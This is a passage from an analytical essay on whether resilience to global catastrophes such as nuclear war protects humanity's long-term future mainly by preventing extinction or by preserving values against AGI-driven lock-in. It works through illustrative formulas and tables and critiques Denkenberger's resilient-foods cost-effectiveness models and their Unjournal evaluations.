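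The commenter who questioned Denkenberger about totalitarianism also doubted that AGI would lock in values at all. The commenter argued that the idea comes from thinkers who imagined AGI as a program with explicit goals, and that it would have seemed less natural if they had started from emulations of human brains. *AGI and Lock-in* answers part of this objection. An emulation would preserve a person's values in more detail than any written rule, and its owners could restart it from the same state as often as they liked. But the paper accepts that human minds drift in ways that serve no purpose, and that copies of one person might come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness. It expects purpose-built AI to be easier to control.

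80,000 Hours notes that new technology could also help a regime's opponents share information and organise resistance. The regime would have to stay ahead of them until its power was secure. That might be hard in the early years after a catastrophe, when it would be short of the electricity, working factories and skilled staff that an AI-run state needs.

### Forecasts for AGI

The sooner AGI arrives, the less time people would have to recover from a catastrophe first. Current forecasts differ by almost two decades. In a July 2026 list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of the institute's expert panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median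 year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction).

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's panel was asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a demanding test. The institute also says, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. MacAskill estimated in 2025 that there was a better than 1 in 3 chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, starting within ten years, according to *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*

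The political effects of banking crises and island storms mostly fade within a decade. After a shock in 2027 that didn't delay AI, such effects would still be present if advanced AI arrived in 2032, but long gone if it arrived in 2050. Nobody knows whether the effects of a much larger catastrophe would fade as quickly.

### Before, during or after AGI

A nuclear war would disrupt AI development. Companies train advanced AI in large data centres that need steady electricity and specialised chips, and only a few countries make the most advanced chips. A war that destroyed the factories making those chips could delay AGI by decades and give values time to recover. Some people also think the extra time would be good in itself, though Beckstead doubted this.

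This weakens Denkenberger's reply in OscarD's scenario of a nuclear war followed by collapse. OscarD thinks rebuilding industry could take tens to hundreds of years. AGI would probably be delayed too, unless some nearly finished systems and the computers to run them survived. The risk that AI makes worse values permanent is greater after a war or pandemic that badly damages politics but spares most data centres and chip factories.

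The danger is greatest if the catastrophe happens while people are building AGI, since values would have almost no time to recover. MacAskill expects a small lead to become decisive during an intelligence explosion. If one country is six months ahead of another and a catastrophe delays the leader by a year, the second country is then six months ahead, and its government may get to decide which values the most powerful AI systems serve. Preparation could also affect which country leads, because a country with reliable backup electricity could keep its data centres running.

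Fear would also change governments' choices. MacAskill thinks that an intelligence explosion could create new catastrophic risks, such as easily available biological weapons, and that governments would then want widespread surveillance for protection. After an attack, voters might demand it. A government could later use the same system to stay in power. Beckstead's worry that less thoughtful people would make irreversible technological mistakes applies most strongly in this situation.

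A catastrophe after AGI would matter less for values if lock-in had already happened. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution with copies of itself and its equipment all over the world, so even a large disaster might leave its goals unchanged. But AGI could arrive years before lock-in, and during those years a war could still determine who controls the AI systems, and resilience could affect the result.

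### A race between recovery and lock-in

A simple calculation combines these points. Suppose that a catastrophe has happened, that it has made values worse, and that they will take *T* years to recover. Let *h* be the chance of lock-in each year, and *L* the share of the future's value that humanity loses if lock-in comes before recovery. The expected loss is

(1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*) × *L*

If recovery takes 50 years and the chance of lock-in is 1% each year, the chance of lock-in before recovery is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. If lock-in would then reduce the future's value by 20%, the expected loss is about 7.9%. With a 0.1% chance of lock-in each year, the expected loss is about 1%.

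| Years for values to recover | Expected loss, 0.1% chance of lock-in a year | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 8.0% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 7.9% | 18.5% |
| 200 | 3.6% | 17.3% | 20.0% |

AGI forecasts give some idea of which column is realistic. A 50% chance of AGI by October 2032 works out to about 11% a year, starting now. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, or about 2% a year. AGI needn't lead to lock-in, so *h* should be lower than either annual figure. A value of 1% would fit the slower forecast if about half of successful AGI projects soon led to lock-in, and the faster forecast if about 1 in 11 did. A value of 0.1% would require lock-in to be rare even after AGI.

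The formula makes several assumptions that could be wrong. It treats the annual chance of lock-in as constant, although forecasters think AGI is more likely to arrive in some decades than in others. It assumes that values stay equally bad for the whole period and then recover all at once. If they improved steadily over the 50 years, the loss at 1% a year would be a little over 4%. It also assumes that lock-in after recovery would leave the world no worse off than if there had been no catastrophe. The 20% figure is invented, and it would be zero if people's values converged after lock-in or if the damaged values were no worse than the ones they replaced.

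The most doubtful assumption is that the catastrophe doesn't change *h*. If the catastrophe makes AGI impossible for *D* years, and lock-in depends on AGI, only the remaining *T* − *D* years are dangerous. A 30-year delay would lower the loss in the main example from 7.9% to 3.6%, and a delay of 50 years or more would eliminate it. But a totalitarian world regime could begin to entrench itself before AGI exists, so some danger would remain during the delay.

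The delay also complicates the case for resilience, because keeping industry running would help both politics and AI development recover. If, without preparation, values would take 50 years to recover and AGI would be impossible for the first 40, the dangerous period would be 10 years and the expected loss 1.9%. If preparation shortened the recovery of values to 30 years but the AGI delay to 5, the dangerous period would be 25 years and the expected loss 4.4%. Even if preparation also halved the damage to values, the loss would be 2.2%, slightly more than without preparation.

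These numbers are deliberately unfavourable. If preparation restored values within 10 years, the dangerous period would be 5 years, and the loss would fall to about 1% even before counting any reduction in damage. Preparation would also save an enormous number of lives either way. But Denkenberger's argument about AI works only if resilience makes politics recover quickly relative to the ability to build AGI, or prevents enough of the damage to values that an early AGI would do little harm.

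## Comparing the two benefits with numbers

MacAskill uses his illustrative figures, 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, to compare fully solving each problem. Removing all the risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as it could be would add 90 points of value with 80% probability, a gain of 72%, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk to survival.

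In symbols, the ratio is

[*S* / (1 − *S*)] × [(1 − *F*) / *F*]

so it grows quickly as survival becomes safer or as surviving futures get worse. Forethought gives a range from 1.9, with S at 65% and F at 50%, up to 9,801, with S at 99% and F at 1%.

These ratios don't show that resilience works mainly through Flourishing, because resilience completely solves neither problem.

Forethought also looks beyond scale. It guesses that failures of Flourishing are about 100 times larger in scale than threats to survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so neglect and tractability roughly cancel. They are less tractable partly because few of them have a technical fix that one company, foundation or country could carry out alone. Forethought contrasts them with threats to survival, which anyone can prepare for by stockpiling protective equipment or building a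 bunker.

If Denkenberger is right, resilience is unusual in being as practical as work on survival while having much of its effect on Flourishing. A single foundation can pay for research on turning wood into sugar, and the benefit would appear decades later as better politics. Whether this is true depends on how strongly food supplies affect politics, which MacAskill's numbers don't measure.

### Which worlds resilience would save

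Phil Trammell's point about which worlds get saved lowers the estimated value of preventing extinction, and Forethought illustrates by how much. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average risk is then 20%, and the average future is worth 10%.

Now suppose that someone's work prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Nearly all such catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so there is a 95% chance that this is the world they have saved (0.38 divided by 0.40). The future they have saved is worth only 1.9% on average, about a fifth of what it seemed to be worth. (Strictly, F is the average over worlds that survive. That comes to 12% here, because the well-run world survives more often, so the fall is more than sixfold.)

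MacAskill thinks this favours work on Flourishing, because he sees little reason to expect that the worlds whose futures people improve will be especially dangerous. Resilience is different because both its benefits come only after a catastrophe, and so mostly in badly run worlds. If a world's future is worth only 1%, preventing a 10% loss of that value protects just 0.1 percentage points.

Trammell's point therefore makes resilience as a whole less valuable compared with other ways of improving the future. It changes the balance between the two benefits only if worlds close to extinction are run even worse than other worlds that suffer a catastrophe. That is plausible for wars and engineered pandemics, since the most reckless governments may build the deadliest weapons. It is much less plausible for a volcanic winter, because how well people run the world doesn't affect volcanic eruptions.

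### The resilient-foods models

Denkenberger has tried to estimate the long-term value of resilient foods by comparing them with research on AGI safety. His 2017 model included only one kind of long-term harm, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. His 2018 update, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, added two more. A catastrophe could make other catastrophes, such as global totalitarianism, more likely, or it could lead to worse values in AGI.

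Resilient foods did about ten times better relative to AGI safety in the new model than in the old one. Denkenberger attributed this largely to the greater long-term harm in the new model. Taken at face value, that would mean about nine-tenths of the harm came from the newly added routes, which mostly involve values.

The change does not support so strong a conclusion. Denkenberger had also started using a survey for some of the main inputs, and had altered the AGI part of the model in a way that doubled the cost-effectiveness of AGI safety. One of the new routes, a higher chance of later catastrophes, could also end in extinction.

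Denkenberger sent the survey to 31 researchers who study global catastrophes and got seven replies, one of them his own. On average, they thought a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 17% of the value of the long-term future.

For the 2022 paper, Denkenberger and colleagues used a survey sent to 32 researchers, eight of whom replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four were affiliated with ALLFED. The average estimate of the loss from a nuclear war was now 42%. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, supplied his own estimates for a second version of the model.

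| Input (5th to 95th percentile, with mean) | Survey-based model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of far-future potential from full-scale nuclear war | 1–90% (42%) | 5–10% (7%) |
| Loss of far-future potential from a 10% food shortfall | 0.03–40% (13%) | 0.001–0.1% (0.03%) |
| Share of the war's long-term harm that planning and research would prevent | 3–90% (30%) | 10–50% (20%) |
| Effectiveness lost because a backup makes war more likely or worse | 1–10% (4%) | 0.1–1% (0.4%) |

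In the published version of the paper, Denkenberger and colleagues vary the inputs across these ranges and report how often resilient foods beat AGI safety. Their survey-based model gives 98% confidence that a dollar spent on resilient foods now would do more long-term good than an extra dollar for AGI safety, and 84% confidence for the 100 millionth dollar. With Sandberg's estimates, the figures are 99% and 93%.

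These percentages cover only the uncertainty inside the models. According to the abstract, the difficulty of predicting civilisation's path "significantly reduces our overall confidence". The comparison also depends on how long the work stays useful, which averages about 20 years in the survey-based model and 75 in Sandberg's. Denkenberger and his co-authors note that AGI would shorten this period, either by destroying humanity or by providing far better technology for surviving a food shock. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, both estimates are much too long.

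### One figure for every kind of harm

The models are less useful for the present question because they don't separate extinction from worse values. Survey respondents had to give a single percentage covering several ways a catastrophe could reduce humanity's potential, including extinction, permanent loss of industry, permanent loss of both industry and cities, values that make further catastrophes more likely, and worse values in AGI.

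The respondents who gave high figures might therefore have been thinking mainly of extinction, mainly of values or of both. The balance can change completely with the total. Let *e* now be the chance that a catastrophe, once it has happened, ends in extinction or permanent collapse. Let *d* be the fraction of the future's value that it destroys if civilisation survives or recovers. The total loss is then

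1 − (1 − *e*) × (1 − *d*)

Suppose that *e* is 5%. The survey's average loss of 42% then requires *d* to be 39%, so damaged values account for most of the loss. Sandberg's 7% requires *d* to be only 2%, so most of the loss comes from extinction and permanent collapse.

Hardly anyone would expect a 10% fall in food production to cause extinction directly, but respondents thought on average that it would destroy 13% of humanity's long-term potential. If all that harm came from shortfalls that led to a full-scale nuclear war, a shortfall would need about a 31% chance of starting one (13 divided by 42). Sandberg's figures imply a chance of only about 0.4%. Either the respondents thought the chance was close to 31%, or they expected instability to do lasting harm in other ways.

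This difference greatly affects the results. In the survey-based model, preparing for 10% shortfalls does about as much for the far future as preparing for nuclear war, because shortfalls are more common. In Sandberg's model, it does about a hundredth as much. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that his estimates would make sense if long-term harm grows more than proportionally with the immediate damage.

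The survey also assumed that the harm was real by asking for the "reduction" in humanity's potential, a word that the paper acknowledges may have biased the answers. A respondent who thought values might improve after a catastrophe had no obvious way to say so. Sandberg's model also rules out that possibility, because its distribution can't go below zero.

### The Unjournal evaluations

The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, chose the 2022 paper for its first evaluation. david_reinstein (2023), in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, introduces the three evaluators: Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst; Anca Hanea, an applied probabilist; and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist. Bates gave the paper an overall rating of 40 out of 100, Hanea gave it 80, and Janzwood gave it 65.

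In *Evaluation 1* (2023), Bates gave the lowest rating and raised the most serious objection, which was that the paper should have compared resilient foods with doing nothing, as well as with AGI safety. Without that comparison, resilient foods could look good only because AGI safety looked bad. Bates also pointed out that the paper didn't consider cases in which resilient foods made the future worse. They could be harmful overall, and the paper would miss this if AGI safety were even more harmful.

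The paper had defended this omission by saying that either kind of work could do harm, and there was no obvious reason to expect more harm from one than the other. That argument might be acceptable for ranking the two, but it can't show that either is better than doing nothing.

Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they could instead have compared resilient foods with the least cost-effective grants that the funder Open Philanthropy was willing to make. They put that benchmark at 0.05 basis points of existential risk per billion dollars (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point) and resilient foods at about 500, or 10,000 times as much. But the median they quote, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the future's value per dollar, would come to 2,000 basis points per billion if the returns stayed constant, which is also far above the benchmark.

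But the reply doesn't answer the objection about harm. The estimate for resilient foods still comes from a model in which they can only help, so comparing it with a more demanding benchmark can't show whether they might do harm.

Bates also found it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The sum seemed to cover inventing the foods, but not spreading the knowledge or ensuring supply chains survived. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that the cost was probably too low and said they had since raised their estimate. A higher cost makes resilience less cost-effective, but it doesn't affect whether the benefit comes from preventing extinction or from protecting values.

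Hanea asked how the authors knew that the model's structure, which affects the balance between the two benefits, was sound when they hadn't tested alternatives. They replied that an earlier version had considered only collapse without recovery, and that the new one included more kinds of harm. That was an improvement, but they still hadn't tested how the result depended on the way they combined those harms.

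The paper also treats nuclear war and AGI as independent. When Hanea asked, the authors agreed that the two would interact in many ways. For example, a war might destroy chip factories or increase the pressure to use autonomous systems. They left these interactions out because covering them would have taken a long section, yet Denkenberger's argument about AI depends on these interactions. The survey's respondents had to judge all this in their heads and include it in one percentage.

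### Separating the two benefits

A simple calculation can separate what the survey combined. Let F be the value the future would have if a catastrophe had happened but done no lasting damage. The expected value after the catastrophe is then

V = F × (1 − *e*) × (1 − *d*)

Permanent totalitarianism counts towards *d*, so a 5% chance of a regime that left almost no value would add about 5 percentage points.

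Suppose F is 0.30, *e* is 2% and *d* is 10%. These inputs are illustrative, and no study has measured them. The value after the catastrophe is 0.30 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.2646. If resilience halves both effects, *e* falls to 1% and *d* to 5%, and the value rises to 0.28215.

Halving only *e* would add 0.0027, while halving only *d* would add 0.0147. So about 84% of the benefit comes from protecting values. (Halving both adds a further 0.00015, because better values are worth slightly more when civilisation is more likely to survive.)

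The formula treats *e* and *d* the same way, so if resilience reduces both by the same proportion, the two benefits are equal when *d* equals *e*. A 2% chance of extinction does as much long-term harm as a guaranteed 2% loss of value among survivors.

F multiplies both benefits of resilience, so a low F makes both smaller without affecting the comparison. The share from values would be 84% whether the future was on track to achieve 10% of its potential or 90%. MacAskill's 36-fold difference, by contrast, depended heavily on F being low.

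The answer depends on how *d* compares with *e*, and their plausible ranges overlap. For nuclear war, the forecasts cited earlier suggest that *e* is very roughly between 0.3% and 5%. In the earlier lock-in example, with a 50-year recovery, *d* was about 1% or 7.9%, depending on the annual chance of lock-in.

| *e* | *d* | Reduction in *e* | Reduction in *d* | Share of benefit from values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
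| 2% | 10% | Half | Half | 84% |
| 2% | 2% | Half | Half | 50% |
| 5% | 1% | Half | Half | 16% |
| 0.3% | 7.9% | Half | Half | 97% |
| 2% | 10% | Half | One-tenth | 52% |
| 2% | 10% | One-tenth | Half | 96% |

The third and fourth rows combine opposite ends of the two ranges, and they support opposite conclusions. The fourth may be more accurate for nuclear winter if Rodriguez is right that enough people would survive and rebuild. An engineered pandemic could have a much higher *e*, and then even a 10% loss of value might matter less than extinction.

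### If the catastrophe improved values

The sign of *d* matters as well as its size. Suppose *e* is still 2%, but surviving a catastrophe would make values 5% better, perhaps because a rebuilt civilisation would avoid some of our mistakes. Then *d* is −5%, and the expected value after the catastrophe is 0.30 × 0.98 × 1.05, or 0.3087.

If resilience halves both effects, the chance of extinction falls to 1% and the improvement falls to 2.5%. The value is then 0.30 × 0.99 × 1.025, or about 0.3044. Resilience has lowered the expected value of the long-term future, even though it has made extinction less likely. With the other inputs unchanged, this happens whenever the improvement without resilience is greater than about 2.1%.

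This result holds only if resilience prevents part of the improvement in values. If people learned to cooperate because of the catastrophe itself, they would still learn to do so if they were fed. The whole 5% improvement would then remain, and halving *e* would raise the value to about 0.3119. The conflict arises only if values improve because people go hungry or because their civilisation collapses and they have to start again.

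Uncertainty about the sign of *d* can greatly shrink the benefit to values without removing it. If *d* is equally likely to be 10% or −5%, its average is 2.5%, and values account for about 56% of the benefit instead of 84%. If good and bad changes in values average to zero, all the expected benefit comes from preventing extinction and permanent collapse, even if the possible changes are very large.

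### How far resilience can reduce each harm

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that resilience reduces *e* and *d* by the same proportion, which is unlikely in practice. A sealed refuge might prevent extinction in a pandemic but do nothing for democracy. Fuel for ordinary farms might keep several countries stable while hardly changing the chance that humanity dies out.

With *e* at 2% and *d* at 10%, a measure that halves *e* has two equal benefits if it also lowers *d* to about 9.1%. Food measures might not achieve even this small reduction if most of the damage to values came from the war and not from hunger.

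The forum post *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* estimates a tiny risk of extinction from nuclear war. A commenter agrees that the direct risk is very small, but argues that most of the existential risk is indirect. If a war with Russia destroyed the economies of NATO countries and their supply of computer chips, China might dominate the world while people were building AGI. The commenter thinks this would greatly increase the chance of permanent totalitarianism.

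This view implies a large *d* but little long-term benefit from resilience. The commenter says the argument applies less to measures that reduce harm in countries outside the war, and would judge food for poor neutral countries mainly by the lives it saves. The post's author agrees, arguing that these countries have too little influence over the most important technologies.

Denkenberger's argument doesn't depend on neutral countries building AGI, though, because he also hopes to keep powerful countries from fighting over food. Another commenter on the post suggests that the world may be likely either to have both resilient foods and continued trade or to have neither, and perhaps to lose industry as well. If so, resilient foods could reduce *d* by much more than one would expect from the number of people they feed.

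The post's author is also far more sceptical about lock-in, and wouldn't be surprised if the chance that a nuclear war leads to lock-in through AI this century were below 1 in 100 million. That figure includes the chance of the war itself, but would still make this part of *d* negligible. A commenter objects to the author's similarly low figure for extinction. If there is a 10% chance that a risk is above 0.001%, the best estimate must be at least 0.0001%, even if the risk is probably close to zero. The same reasoning applies to lock-in. Knowing of only a few unlikely routes to it doesn't justify near certainty that it won't happen.

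Resilience could also make *d* worse. Backup supplies might help a dictatorship stay in power, or a quick industrial recovery might allow people to build AGI before their politics had recovered. If resilience in the main example halved *e* from 2% to 1% but raised *d* from 10% to 11%, the value would be 0.30 × 0.99 × 0.89, or about 0.2643, slightly less than without resilience. A small political side effect could therefore cancel the benefit of halving the risk of extinction. Bates said the paper should have considered this kind of harm.

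### Moral hazard

A backup might also make a catastrophe more likely. If leaders believed their people could survive a nuclear winter, they might build more weapons or take greater risks. Denkenberger and colleagues call this moral hazard, and it is the only harmful effect their models include.

They doubt that a leader deciding whether to launch would think much about famine in other countries. They are more concerned about the size of arsenals, because Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason for reducing the Soviet arsenal. They estimate the effect as follows:

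1. Arsenals changed by about 20% while the Cold War was still going on.
2. This might have reduced the damage from a war by only 10%, because the extra weapons would have hit less crowded targets.
3. Nuclear winter had raised the expected death toll from hundreds of millions to billions, an increase of roughly 1,000%.
4. Dividing 10% by 1,000% gives 0.01, so a backup would lose about 1% of its effectiveness.

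The survey-based model uses an average of 4%, in case this is too low. Sandberg's model uses 0.4%, partly because the Soviet Union may have cut its arsenal to save money.

The last step probably understates the effect. If a tenfold increase in expected deaths reduced the damage from a war by 10%, removing the fear of famine should bring back most of that 10%, not just 1%. That would put the loss of effectiveness near the top of the survey-based model's range. The estimate also relies on one episode, during which many other things were changing.

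Even a 10% increase in the likelihood of catastrophes wouldn't matter much if resilience worked well. In the main example, a catastrophe destroys 11.8% of the future's value without resilience and 5.95% with it, so catastrophes would have to become almost twice as likely before the long-term benefit disappeared.

If resilience worked badly, the margin would be much smaller. Suppose it reduced both *e* and *d* by only 5% of their size. A catastrophe would then destroy 11.2% of the future's value, and a rise of just over 5% in the chance of catastrophe would cancel the benefit. The most dangerous backup is therefore one that leaders trust but that would fail when people needed it. Realistic trials of resilient foods would help prevent such misplaced trust, because they could show governments how much of the population would still go hungry.
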